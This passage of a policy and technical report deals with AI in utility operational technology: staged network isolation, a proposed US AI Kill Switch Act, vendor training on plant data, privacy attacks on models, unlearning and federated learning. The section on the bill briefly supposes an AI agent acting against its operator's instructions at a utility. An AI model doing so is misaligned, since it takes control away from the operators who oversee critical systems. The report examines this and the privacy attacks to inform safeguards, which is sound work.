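Hutchison described full isolation as probably the last measure an operator would take. The agencies recommend cutting connections in stages as the threat grows, with the trigger for each stage written down in advance. Their example is a fictitious electricity transmission company with five stages. At the imaginary water works, the same stages would affect the two AI functions as follows:

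| Stage | Demand forecast in the cloud | Dosing model on site |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop remote workers from reaching OT | Keeps running | Keeps running, without the vendor's remote support |
| 2. Stop staff elsewhere on the premises from reaching OT remotely | Keeps running | Keeps running; engineers must go to the machine to adjust it |
| 3. Cut all links between OT and other networks | Stops | Keeps running until the licence runs out |
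| 4. Cut less important links to other operators' OT | Already off | Loses any readings from neighbouring companies |
| 5. Isolate OT completely | Already off | Runs only if everything it needs is inside |

Most cloud AI stops at the third stage, so staff should hand over to fallback control before then. A planned isolation gives them time to do this while the AI is still working. They can save its latest forecast, compare it with the fallback's settings and make the change at a quiet hour. If the vendor suspends the account without notice, the works has to make the same change with no preparation.

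The fourth stage can cause a less obvious failure if the dosing model uses turbidity (cloudiness) readings from a company upstream to anticipate dirty water. When that link closes, the model may keep using the last reading it received. Engineers should mark old readings as invalid and test beforehand whether the model's doses are acceptable without them.

The agencies advise operators to get expert help if they want to keep data diodes running during isolation, because a badly installed one can disrupt operations.

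The agencies recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems at the same time, because a test of one system may not reveal what it shares with the others. If the works disconnected only its dosing equipment, for example, the model might still get the time from a pumping station that stayed online. The agencies also want a paper copy of the plan.

Once the plant is isolated, staff need to check that it stays that way. The agencies suggest inspecting routing tables, the lists that tell network equipment where to send data, and regularly testing whether outside networks can reach the plant. These checks could miss an AI device that sends telemetry straight to its vendor through its own mobile modem. Engineers have to find such devices by inspecting the equipment.

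The agencies warn that isolated systems miss security updates and that outside experts can no longer see what is happening in the plant. Staff also rely more on USB drives, and the computers that scan those drives may be out of date. An AI model can also become outdated during isolation, so after three months staff should test it again before they give it back any authority.

### Cost, and dependencies nobody has listed

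Richard Forno of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, told CSO Online that CISA's plan requires many resources on hot standby (ready to take over at once) and that companies will often refuse to pay for them. Hutchison accepted that operators would have to invest in working out what they need and perhaps in redesigning their systems, and she hopes the guidance will influence multi-year spending plans. Public money is scarce. ComplexDiscovery's *CISA's CI Fortify rewrites the disconnection playbook for critical infrastructure* points to a New York grant programme for water utilities, but the programme totals $2.5 million for the whole state.

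Forno's objection is strong for a whole plant but weaker for a single AI function. The fallback has to meet the service target but need not perform as well as the AI. The cooling plant where AI saved about 9% of energy would lose about a quarter of the annual saving, or just over 2% of its yearly cooling energy, if it spent three months of the year on its rule-based program. That is a modest loss for a plant that already has a working fallback. The burden is much greater where people have to replace the AI.

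Complete isolation is also too expensive for some operators. WaterISAC, a security information-sharing group for water utilities, notes in *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026) that many utilities can't physically isolate every site. A company with fifty pumping stations spread across a county may have to use a public carrier to link them. For links that the operator can't cut, the guidance from CISA and its partners recommends strong encryption and an emergency plan for losing them. If the carrier fails, a model at the main works that needs readings from all fifty stations may fail too.

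James Winebrenner, chief executive of the network security company Elisity, told CSO Online that operators can't plan to work without third parties until they can list them. He added, "Most operators can't." He gave no figures, and his company sells products that would help operators make that list. The claim is plausible for AI, though, because an operator may know its equipment supplier but not which company's model the supplier uses or whose cloud runs it. The record of connections has to include at least those companies.

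CISA offers operators help with this work, but its capacity is uncertain. It has begun trial assessments of how well individual operators could function in isolation. Its regional offices, which will do much of the work, have lost many staff, although the agency has approval to hire 329 people. *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026) reported in September that the agency would scale back some services for infrastructure. CISA's strategic plan promises new guidance on third-party dependencies but mentions AI only briefly, according to *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026).

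CI Fortify is voluntary, and the Australian Signals Directorate has no power to enforce its version. Even so, Crowell & Moring expects regulators, insurers and courts to refer to CISA's advice after an incident. Operators also have existing legal duties, which a later section covers.

### When a government orders the shutdown

In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the federal government order a developer to stop its model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026, and it has not become law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the newly elected members take their seats. If Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027, its sponsors will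 have to reintroduce it.

The details below come from the text Lieu's office published, dated ten days before the bill's introduction. The bill would bind companies that offer very large AI systems to others, for example through a hosted service, and earn at least $500 million a year from them. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, which would include the leading language models and exclude almost any dosing model or anomaly detector. It would not bind a water company, because a water company doesn't sell access to AI, but the company could lose a service it buys from a provider that is bound.

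Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". Such incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include a loss of control, for which the text sets no minimum harm, such as a system acting against its operator's instructions in critical infrastructure. An AI agent that ignored an instruction at one utility could lead to an order that stops the same model at every other utility. However, the order would have to be proportionate, and suspending one account might be enough.

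When CISA writes rules under the bill, it must consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. It must also consider a graduated approach, which could include slowing a model down or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The bill does not require CISA to adopt any of these measures. Its section on emergency orders does not require a working backup before the model stops, and it provides no exemption or delay for infrastructure.

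Operators might get little warning. The developer would have to notify users "to the extent practicable", and only once it had received the order. If a waterworks gets the model through an equipment supplier, the notice may go to the supplier first. Only the developer could ask the Secretary to reconsider, and it would have 48 hours to do so. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, so even a mistaken shutdown could last seven days before the first ruling. The developer would have a strong reason to comply at once, because violating an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

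The bill could also make it harder to buy AI that runs offline. A developer can't remotely stop a copy in an air-gapped plant, and it's unclear from the bill whether it would need that ability. If CISA's rules required it, a developer might refuse to supply air-gapped copies or sell them with licences that expire unless it renews them every few weeks. CISA would then be requiring the kind of licence that it asks vendors to identify as an obstacle under CI Fortify.

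## What happens to plant data when a vendor trains on it?

An operator that connects an AI product to its vendor must also decide what the vendor may do with the data it receives. A vendor's promise to use plant data only to provide and improve the service could cover four activities, and each leaves the data in a different place.

### Four uses of plant data

| Use | What the vendor does | What remains afterwards |
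|---|---|---|
| Inference | Runs a finished model on the operator's readings or documents | Nothing in the model, whose parameters do not change |
| Storage of prompts and logs | Keeps questions, files, readings and answers, for example to investigate faults | A readable copy, until someone deletes it |
| Tuning for one operator | Adjusts a separate copy of the model to fit that plant | Traces of the data in a model that only that operator uses |
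| Training a shared model | Adjusts a model that it sells to many customers | Traces of the data in a model that other companies run |

A model can use plant data during inference without having been trained on it, though inference and training are easy to confuse. The document search tool at Diablo Canyon answers questions about the plant's internal records, although its vendor trained the models on public records. Tools like this usually find the relevant pages and add them to the prompt, so a detailed answer about a plant is not evidence that anyone trained a model on its files.

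Those pages may still end up in a log, which can expose more than a trained model because anyone who opens it can read the original words and numbers. A vendor might also keep a month of prompts for troubleshooting and later train on them, if its terms allow it. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate advise operators to inspect prompts and outputs for sensitive data and to track what leaves the network, which reduces what reaches the vendor's logs.

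When a vendor tunes a model for one operator, traces of the plant data stay in that private model only if the vendor keeps it separate. The vendor could copy the tuned parameters, or the data used to tune them, into its general product.

### Diagrams that last and readings that fade

The agencies ask operators to give priority to two classes of OT data. One is engineering configuration data, which includes network diagrams, asset inventories, logic diagrams, schematics, safety information and documents on the sequence of operations. At a water works, much of this data may stay accurate for twenty years, long after the vendor's contract has ended.

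Ephemeral OT data consists of short-lived measurements such as voltage, temperature, pressure and flow. The agencies warn that a model trained on these measurements may store them "statistically", meaning as patterns in its parameters, so deleting the original data may not remove every trace.

Suppose a meter on the main to a brewery records the flow every 15 minutes, and each batch of beer draws 60 cubic metres of water over two hours. If the record shows three surges a day in spring and five from May, a competitor can work out that production has risen by two-thirds. Two weeks without surges in August would reveal the annual shutdown. At the water works, level readings might show that the storage tank is at its lowest at 8 a.m. every weekday, with three hours' supply left. An attacker would then know when stopping the pumps would cut off customers soonest.

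A model can forecast the brewery's demand well only if it captures the same routine. Even if the water company deletes the meter readings, anyone who can query the model can still ask for a typical Monday in June and get a forecast that shows the five surges.

A utility's data can expose its customers as well as its equipment. *Privacy-Preserving Analytics for Smart Meter (AMI) Data* (2025) describes how detailed electricity readings from homes can show when people wake up, leave and return. *Evaluating Privacy Measures for Load Hiding* (2024) lists other private details that researchers consider detectable from electricity use, including employment status and illness.

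### What an attacker can get from a model

Memorisation means a model retains information specific to particular training examples, beyond the general pattern. The cleanest way to measure it is to train the same model twice, with and without those examples, and compare the two versions' errors on them.

In training-data extraction, an attacker recovers the content of training examples from the model's output. For example, someone might prompt a chatbot and get back a page of a plant's confidential shutdown procedure.

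Membership inference reveals less, because the attacker already has a record and learns only whether the vendor trained on it. Models tend to make smaller errors on their own training data, so the attacker trains practice models with and without the record and checks which group the vendor's model resembles. A successful attack may do little harm to a water works that openly uses the vendor's product. The same technique could help an operator that suspects its vendor of breaking a promise not to train on its data, since the operator already has the records.

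### Evidence from language models

The clearest examples of extraction come from language models. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers obtained long, nearly word-for-word passages of books from commercial models. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research, which found that text is easier to extract when the model is larger and when the text appears more often in the training data.

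A model can produce a passage that matches its training data without having memorised it, because a capable model may copy text already in the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) found that models could reproduce similar text from outside their training data at essentially the same rate as text from within it. The paper therefore counts a passage as extracted only if the model was more likely to produce it than similar text from outside the training data.

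A plant's control logic most closely resembles computer code. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OpenAI retracted the coding test SWE-bench Verified after finding that leading models reproduced its reference solutions almost word for word.

None of this research used industrial documents, which could leak more or less than the material studied. A plant's control program could be less likely to leak because it may appear only once in a vendor's training data, while well-known books and code appear on many websites. But an engineering archive can hold dozens of nearly identical revisions of the same procedure, and a vendor that tunes a model on the archive may train on it several times, which could make leaks more likely. Because a leaked diagram stays useful for so long, operators have good reason to keep configuration data out of any shared language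 model, even without direct evidence of a leak.

### Evidence from forecasting models

Most AI in OT predicts numbers. In *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025) tested membership inference on such models, using electricity readings from Portugal and recordings of brain activity (EEG). In each run, they trained a forecasting model on 20 customers or patients and tried to tell them apart from 20 others. They call the electricity customers households, but many were probably businesses, because they kept only customers with an average load of at least about 50 kW, far more than a home uses.

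The table gives the best result of any attack on N-HiTS, the more accurate of the study's two forecasting models. For single records, the attack was allowed to flag one outsider's record in a thousand by mistake. For all of a person's or customer's records together, it was allowed no false flags.

| What the attacker tried to detect | Practice models could include the target's data | Practice models used only other people's data |
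|---|---|---|
| One record of electricity use | 6.7% detected | 0.9% |
| All of a customer's electricity records | 73% | 13% |
| One EEG record | 23% | 2.4% |
| All of a patient's EEG records | 100% | 42% |

A plant's whole history is thus much easier to detect than one stretch of it, because many weak signals add up. The results for whole customers varied widely between runs, as expected with only 20 customers in each group. The 73% result also depends on the attacker having data from the customers being tested and being able to train dozens of practice models on it. The vendor could do that, but few outsiders could. An operator checking its vendor would be somewhere in between, because it would have its own data but not the other customers' data.

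*A new membership inference attack that spots memorization* (2025) found that models for filling gaps in time series can also leak information about their training data. Neither experiment recovered the readings themselves from a model.

The evidence is more reassuring for large general-purpose forecasting models, which developers train on data from many fields. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) compared the errors of Amazon's Chronos on 299 stretches of rainfall data from its training files with its errors on 300 stretches from nearby gauges that were not in the files. Memorisation should have made the errors smaller on the training data, but they were slightly larger in all four versions of the model. After adjusting for how hard each stretch was to forecast, the researchers put an upper limit of 5 to 6% on any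 advantage on the training data. However, they could have reliably detected only an advantage of at least 11.5%.

They then added copies of rainfall records to the training data of several models and continued the training. Exact copies became detectable after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model, except in Moirai, where they never did. They estimated that Chronos's original training had covered each day of the rainfall records only about once.

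A vendor that tunes a model on only a few plants, however, might go through their data ten times. Ten exposures were enough for the researchers to detect exact copies in the models that memorised fastest. The plant data would also make up a large share of the training data and come last, so no later data would overwrite it. Yang and colleagues list both the large share and the late position among the reasons their experiment made memorisation easier than ordinary training does.

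### The vendors' case

A vendor can fairly argue that training a model on data from many plants poses little risk to any one of them. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) concludes that membership inference attacks are a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that overestimating them leads developers to make their models needlessly worse. According to *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), membership inference does little better than guessing on general-purpose models as their training data grows. Johansson and colleagues also found that their attacks became less successful as they included more customers.

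The argument is strongest for ordinary readings in a large pool, but a supplier of AI for chlorine dosing may have only a few dozen customers. That is closer to the 20 in the electricity experiment than to the pool of data used to train Chronos. Averages can also hide the data most at risk. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) notes that leaked examples are often outliers. *diffGHOST* (2026) found that risk was also uneven in a model that generates travel routes, with 18% of the categories in one dataset at least potentially at risk. Data from a plant with unusual equipment, or from the week of a major accident, may therefore be more exposed than a typical customer's data.

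The vendor's argument also covers only the model, not the stored training data. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that someone with only a trained model must mount an attack to learn anything about its training data. An intruder who breaks into the vendor's training store can read the files directly. For most plants, that store is probably the greater danger, and a vendor may try to make it safe by removing names or combining data from many sites.

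### "Anonymised" and "aggregated" data

A plant's data still shows its pattern of operation after its name is removed. Ravi (2026), in *Your bids are showing*, measured how often that pattern identifies the plant. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, publishes each generating unit's name and its hourly offers to sell electricity. PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, publishes similar data with codes instead of names. Ravi masked the Texas data the way PJM does, then tried to identify the plants from public records of their capacity, output and hours of operation.

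In 2025, the method ranked the right plant first for 25% of the 366 units whose identity Ravi could check, and in the top five for 45%. For gas-fired steam units, it ranked the right plant first in 75% of cases. The overall first-place rate fell to 15% for 2026, mostly because the public records for that year were still incomplete.

One masked unit had a capacity of about 760 megawatts. Seventy plants had roughly that capacity, and capacity alone ranked the true plant ninth. But the masked unit had offered no power on 150 days of the year, and a generator at the true plant had been idle on 126 of those days. At the plant that fitted best on capacity, the best-matching generator had been idle on 48 of them. Together with monthly output and other clues, the maintenance days put the true plant first.

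Ravi did not try to identify PJM's units, though he expects the method to work there. It would be harder to use on water works, because few public records show their hourly operation. But an attacker may find other clues, such as notices of planned shutdowns, and a vendor's data is usually far more detailed than a list of price offers. The same weakness affects data about utility customers. *Dataset on residential electricity load profiles in Switzerland* (2026) warns that customers could find their own record by comparing the data with their bills. If the data also identified the building, they might then find a neighbour's record, so the researchers removed the building identifier for most homes.

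Aggregation also fails when a company can subtract its own data from the total. If a vendor publishes the total output of 16 waterworks and one company runs 15 of them, that company can calculate the sixteenth's output exactly. Ravi demonstrated this with a 600-megawatt unit that was offline for 56 days in 2025. Its outages were not visible in the total for its group of 309 units, but he recovered them in full by subtracting the other units' output.

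Rules about group size don't prevent this. Colorado lets utilities release a total if it covers at least 15 customers and none accounts for more than 15% of it. The totals for the two main types of gas unit in Ravi's data would have met that rule every day of 2025, yet someone who knew the other units' offers could still have worked out the remaining unit's offer exactly.

Totals protect plants reasonably well from people who know less. An outsider who knew only when a fossil-fuel unit was offline could estimate how much of its power it offered at high prices, but the estimates correlated weakly with the true values (0.32). The correlation across all units was 0.77, mainly because of a few renewable and hydro units with unusual prices. An operator therefore needs to know who else contributes to a total and what they already know.

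Artificial data made from real readings can also leak information about them. *Evaluating Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs in Synthetic Smart Grid Data* (2025) found that partly artificial datasets leaked almost as much as the real data. Adding random noise to totals gives stronger protection, as the next section explains, but a model can't learn to recognise a failing pump from monthly totals. That requires more detailed data, which also makes the plant easier to identify.

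### Why deletion is hard after training

If an operator withdraws permission to train on its data, the vendor can delete the stored files, but the model already trained on them remains. Training adjusts all the model's parameters together to fit every customer's data, so no single parameter holds one plant's data.

When readings are taken over time, a single reading can also appear in many training examples. In the electricity experiment, each example covered 120 hours (100 of input and 20 to predict), and a new example started every hour. Each reading therefore appeared in up to 120 examples, and removing one day's 24 readings would affect 143 examples (24 + 120 − 1).

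*Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (Ye, 2026) distinguishes four levels of deletion, each stricter than the last. At the first, the vendor stops training the model to predict the deleted readings but can still use them as inputs. The second also removes them from the inputs. The third also removes anything calculated from them, such as averages and estimates that fill gaps, and the fourth also covers their influence on how developers designed and chose the model. In Ye's tests on stock-market data, the second level removed about 25% more examples than the first, so two firms that agree to delete a year of data may mean quite different things.

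### Full and sharded retraining

The surest way to remove a plant's data from a model is to discard the model and train a new one without that data. This can be prohibitively expensive for a large language model, but the models typical of OT are much smaller. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On Unlearning for Time-series Forecasting*, retrained small forecasting models in 9 to 32 seconds on average, and retraining Ye's models took 3 to 18 minutes on one AI chip. A vendor of such models can't reasonably refuse because of computing cost. The vendor needs to have kept the other customers' data and the original training program, and to test the new model before anyone relies on it.

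Retraining the model on the vendor's computers also doesn't change copies customers have already installed. An air-gapped plant could keep running the old model for years, so a shared model is much harder to withdraw than one the vendor tuned for a single operator.

A vendor can make it easier to delete data from a trained model by preparing before training. In sharded training, which Bourtoule and colleagues described in 2021, the vendor splits the data into shards, trains a separate small model on each and combines their answers. With 20 equal shards, each record affects only one small model, so the vendor can remove a record by retraining that model, which repeats about 5% of the training.

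How much retraining sharding avoids depends on how the vendor divides the data. If it scatters records at random, a plant with just 45 records will have data in about 18 of the 20 shards on average, and removing the plant means retraining 90% of the model. If it puts each plant's data in one shard, removing the plant means retraining 5%. The drawback of sharding is that each small model learns from a twentieth of the data. If the full dataset includes 40 pump failures, a shard will contain two on average, which is very little to learn from.

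### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model so that it behaves as if the vendor had never used the deleted data. One approach is to push the model towards larger errors on that data, and another is to train it on false answers. The right comparison is with a model retrained without the data. Shi and colleagues made this comparison on four public datasets, and their results for air-quality readings include these:

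| Method | Difference from the retrained model's forecasts | Forecasting error on new data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 6.6% | 0.25 | None |
| Full retraining | None, by definition | 0.26 | 26 seconds |
| RDTU, the researchers' own method | 4.6% | 0.26 | 12 seconds |
| TS-Unlearn | 7.6% | 0.27 | 8 seconds |
| Random false answers | 54% | 0.61 | 1 second |
| NegGrad+, which enlarges errors | 162% | 1.59 | 10 seconds |

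Two of these methods ruined the forecasts. On two of the four datasets, including this one, every method except RDTU moved the model further from the retrained one. RDTU did better but saved only about 15 seconds here, and its developers warn that it offers no formal or legal guarantee of erasure.

Ye's results are similarly discouraging. He tested four methods of removing the influence of data from 2020 on three types of model that forecast how much share prices would fluctuate, and compared the results with models retrained without that data. Only one of the 12 combinations stayed close to the retrained model in all four test periods, and that seems to be because a fixed setting in the method happened to suit that model and year.

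### Checking that the data is gone

A model may still forecast a plant well after the plant's data is deleted, so forecast accuracy is the wrong test of deletion. In one of Ye's comparisons, a model that had never trained on 2020 scored 0.51 when predicting that year, against 0.55 for one that had, because it had learned enough from the other years. A model could likewise predict the brewery's surges from what other breweries do.

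Tests of a model's output can also make deletion look more complete than it is. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) found internal differences between models that passed such tests and models retrained without the data.

Conversely, an audit may find nothing because the data left little trace in the model. In Ye's tests, data from the turbulent pandemic year of 2020 left the strongest traces in every type of model, while calmer years left almost none. Models trained with and without a calm year's data can behave so similarly that an audit cannot tell whether the vendor deleted it. Audits for whole datasets are improving. *TSFMAudit* (2026), which tested one on six forecasting models and 187 datasets, reports better results than earlier methods but still calls the task challenging.

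A retraining record that lists the data used, the date and the resulting model version is better evidence of deletion. Operators have to ask for this record-keeping before training starts, because a vendor that never recorded which plants' data it used can't show later that it left one plant's data out.

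## Can plants share data for training without giving it away?

An operator that keeps all its data out of vendors' training avoids these risks, but its models then learn from only one plant's history, in which serious faults are rare. If a type of pump fails once in ten years at each site, the training data from one site will include one failure a decade, while data from a hundred sites will include about ten a year. Wind farms have the same problem with ice on turbine blades. *Prototype-based Heterogeneous Federated Learning for Blade Icing Detection in Wind Turbines* (2025) notes that icing is so infrequent that normal operation dominates the records.

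The December 2025 guidance contains the same tension. CISA and its co-authors are wary of vendors training on plant data, but they want operators to keep refining their models with new OT data.

### What pooling gains

Yang, Weller and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative System Failure Prognostics via Federated Longitudinal-Survival Modeling*, measured the benefit on simulated jet engines from NASA. Their model used sensor readings to predict how many more flights an engine would complete before it failed. They divided the training engines in each of four datasets among ten imaginary sites. Then they compared training at each site alone, training on all the data in one place, and federated learning, in which sites exchange model parameters instead of data. The table gives the typical error in flights (root mean square, which counts large errors more heavily):

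| Dataset | Each site alone, on average | Federated | All data in one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operating condition, one fault type | 26.9 | 17.7 | 17.3 |
| Six conditions, one fault type | 24.9 | 18.0 | 19.0 |
| One condition, two fault types | 27.9 | 17.6 | 13.4 |
| Six conditions, two fault types | 22.5 | 20.4 | 16.0 |

Pooling the data reduced the error by 24% to 52%. It also protected sites from bad luck. In the first dataset, where each site had about ten engines, the worst site's error was 36.5 flights when it trained alone. All the engines came from one simulator, though, so the sites had more in common than real plants would.

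The 2024 study *Wind turbine condition monitoring based on intra- and inter-farm federated learning* used real data from 12 turbines at three wind farms to train models that predict the normal temperature of a gearbox bearing, so that an unexpectedly hot bearing would stand out. Models trained on one turbine's data were wrong by 1.44°C on average. When four turbines at the same farm trained a model together and each then tuned it on its own data, the average error fell to 0.87°C. With shared training, 18 days of data were enough to match the best model that a single turbine could train on 84 days. Needing less data is most useful at a new plant, or after a new part has made the old records unrepresentative. The study tested no more than 12 weeks of data, so the gain could be much smaller for a plant with years of records. It also measured temperature errors, not how many faults the models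 caught.

Adding data from other plants can also make a model less accurate. Two water works may need different chemical doses at the same river cloudiness because their rivers differ in other ways. A model given only the cloudiness gets contradictory examples. The training data must include more about each works, but those details also make the works easier to identify.

### The alternatives to handing over data

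| Method | What leaves the plant | Whom the operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on site | Nothing, if the vendor receives neither telemetry nor the tuned model | Its own staff, and the vendor for the starting model |
| Federated learning | Updated model parameters | Whoever combines the updates, and the other plants |
| Differential privacy | Depends on where the noise is added | Whoever adds the noise |
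| Secure enclave | Encrypted data | The chip maker, and whoever checked the program |
| Synthetic data | Artificial records | Whoever builds the generator, which can be the operator |

### Tuning a vendor's model on site

The vendor supplies a trained model, and the operator trains it further on its own hardware with its own data and keeps the resulting model. Traces of plant data remain in that model, so staff who send it to the vendor to investigate a fault may be sending some of that data too.

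Tuning can greatly improve accuracy. In the wind study, a model trained across all three farms was wrong by 6.92°C on average before tuning and by 0.97°C afterwards. But the vendor never sees the plant's failures, so its next model is no better at recognising them. The operator also has to repeat the tuning whenever it adopts a new version, so it must keep the data and the program it used for tuning.

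A new plant may have too little data for tuning. Jonas and Meyer (2025), in *Fault detection in new wind turbines with limited data*, tested an alternative on seven turbines from seven wind farms. They converted a new turbine's readings into those that a turbine with a long history would have produced, then used the older turbine's model to look for faults. Compared with a model trained on the new turbine alone, this improved the F1 score, a combined measure of missed faults and false alarms, by 16.8% with two weeks of data and 10.3% with a month. The method also beat ordinary tuning. It learns the conversion from both turbines' readings, so an operator can use it freely within its own fleet but needs another owner's data to use it beyond that fleet.

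### Federated learning

In federated learning, a central server sends every plant the same model. Each plant trains its copy on its own data and returns the new parameters. The server averages them, giving more weight to plants with more data, and sends out the result for another round. For each parameter w, the calculation is

new w = (n₁ × w₁ + n₂ × w₂ + n₃ × w₃ + …) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + …)

where n₁ is the number of records at the first plant and w₁ is the value that plant returned.

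Suppose three water works train a dosing model in which w is the extra chemical needed for each unit of cloudiness:

| Works | Records | Value of w after local training | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 0.5 | 60% |
| B | 3,000 | 0.6 | 30% |
| C | 1,000 | 1.2 | 10% |

The new value is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.60. That suits A and B but is half the value from C's own data, so C would add too little chemical if it used the shared model without tuning. Similarly, in the wind study, the model shared across the three farms was off by 16.65°C at Penmanshiel, a Scottish farm that supplied only a small part of the data. Tuning reduced the error to 0.82°C. That was better than the 1.00°C error from training each turbine's model alone, but worse than the 0.40°C error from training only across Penmanshiel's own turbines.

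Federated learning has also done well on a grid problem. *FedAvgIm* (Hoang, Hollweg and colleagues, 2026) used it to model how inverters respond to small disturbances. Inverters connect solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid. Grid engineers need to know how they respond because inverters can interact and destabilise the grid, but manufacturers keep their control designs secret, and measuring one inverter thoroughly can take hours. In simulations of nine inverters with only 40 to 390 training samples each, federated learning came close to the accuracy of training on pooled data. It consistently beat both training on each inverter's data alone and adapting a model from another inverter.

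There is less evidence from working sites. *Private Computation Space* (2026) describes six months of use at greenhouses and research farms in New York, where a federated model was trained to identify crops in photographs that stayed on site. Mistakes there have much less serious consequences than mistakes in a control room.

Differences between plants are the main threat to accuracy. In the jet-engine data with two fault types, federated learning was much less accurate than pooling the data. *Maximizing Model Generalization for Machine Condition Monitoring* (2023) mentions an earlier method that assumed all sites had experienced the same faults and ignored sites whose models scored poorly. But sites with the same faults gain less from sharing data, and a site with a poor score may be the one that had an unusual failure. *A Behaviour-Aware Federated Forecasting Framework for Distributed Stand-Alone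 Wind Turbines* (2026) instead groups turbines that behave alike and trains one model per group, though each model then learns from fewer turbines.

The parameters that a plant returns can reveal its data. Suppose a simple model multiplies a flow reading by one parameter and adds a second. After one ordinary training step on one reading, the change in the first parameter divided by the change in the second equals the reading. If they changed by 0.12 and 0.04, the reading was 3. Readings are far harder to separate after many training steps on thousands of them, but *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Framework for Distributed Chemical Process Optimization* (Pipattaratonchai and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) warns that an attacker may still be able to reconstruct raw data from the updates.

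Secure aggregation hides each plant's update from the server. Each pair of plants shares a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. These numbers cancel in the total, so the server can compute only the sum of the updates. But in a group of three, two plants that work together can subtract their own updates from the sum to recover the third plant's. Secure aggregation also makes sabotage harder to spot, because the server can't inspect an update from a plant that an attacker controls.

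Each training round requires a two-way connection, which conflicts with keeping a plant isolated. In Pipattaratonchai and Aueawatthanaphisut's test with data from three chemical plants, the error settled after 40 rounds, but most of the improvement came in the first five. Staff at an air-gapped plant could carry files in and out five times, but doing so 40 times, with a security check each time, would be a considerable burden.

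### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one plant from a published result, whether the result is a total or a trained model. It does this by adding random noise. Let D be the data from all plants and D′ the same data without one plant. A calculation M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

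and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If it is small, the results look almost the same whether or not the plant took part. The last column below assumes an attacker who starts with even odds that the plant took part:

| ε | Most that one plant can multiply the chance of any result | Most certain the attacker can become |
|---|---|---|
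| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 8 | About 3,000 times | 99.97% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks usually achieve less. Still, a vendor that advertises differential privacy with ε = 8 guarantees very little protection.

In the earlier example, a company that ran 15 of 16 water works could calculate the output of the sixteenth. Suppose no works can produce more than 100 megalitres a day. A standard method of differential privacy adds noise with an average size of 100 ÷ ε, so at ε = 1 the published total is off by 100 megalitres on average. The company can still subtract its own output, but the answer is too uncertain to be useful. The noise also makes the total less accurate for everyone else. If the true total is 800 megalitres, the average error is 12.5%. With 1,600 works and a total of 80,000 megalitres, it is about 0.1%. Differential privacy therefore works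 much better for large pools than for a vendor with a few dozen customers.

Publishing repeatedly weakens the guarantee. By the simplest accounting, 30 daily totals at ε = 1 each give ε = 30 for the month. To keep the whole month at ε = 1, the vendor would have to add 30 times as much noise to each total.

Operators should also ask whether the vendor's ε covers a whole plant or only a single reading. A meter that reports every 15 minutes produces 35,040 readings a year, so ε = 1 for each reading guarantees only ε = 35,040 for the year, which is no meaningful protection.

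A common training method caps each plant's influence on the model's parameters and then adds noise. This undermines the best reason for sharing, which is to learn from failures that other plants have had. If only one plant has ever had a certain failure, a model that learned to recognise it would reveal that plant's data. Strong protection for whole plants therefore prevents the model from learning to recognise a failure reliably until several plants have had it.

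If the operator doesn't trust the vendor to add the noise, each plant can add its own before sending anything. The total is then less accurate because it includes every plant's noise. With 16 plants, the typical error is four times as large as when the vendor adds noise once.

### Secure enclaves and synthetic data

A secure enclave is a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted and blocks access by the computer's other software and even its administrator. Before a plant releases the key to its data, the chip sends a signed fingerprint of the program that will run, so the plant can check that it is the training program it agreed to. Because the program trains on the real pooled data, the model loses no accuracy, though training may be slower.

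The finished model can still reveal training data once it leaves the enclave. The enclave may also have flaws. In 2018, researchers published Foreshadow, an attack on Intel's SGX enclaves that could extract the keys used to sign those fingerprints. With such a key, an attacker could make an unprotected computer pass for a genuine enclave.

An operator can share synthetic data by training a generator on its real records and releasing the artificial records it produces. The operator can do this on site and inspect the output before sharing it. The smart-meter research in the previous section found that artificial records can still leak real ones. Training the generator with differential privacy prevents this but reduces accuracy.

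Rare faults are also a problem for synthetic data. A synthetic-data generator trained on two pump failures can produce a thousand variations on them, but it has no information about a third kind. It may also remove the signs of a fault. Jonas and Meyer point out that an earlier method for converting turbine readings had nothing to stop it from turning abnormal readings into healthy ones. CISA and its co-authors list dependence on synthetic data among the things operators should guard against. An engineering simulator, like the one that produced the jet-engine data, avoids copying any plant's records but includes only the faults its designers thought of.

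### Pools that operators can join

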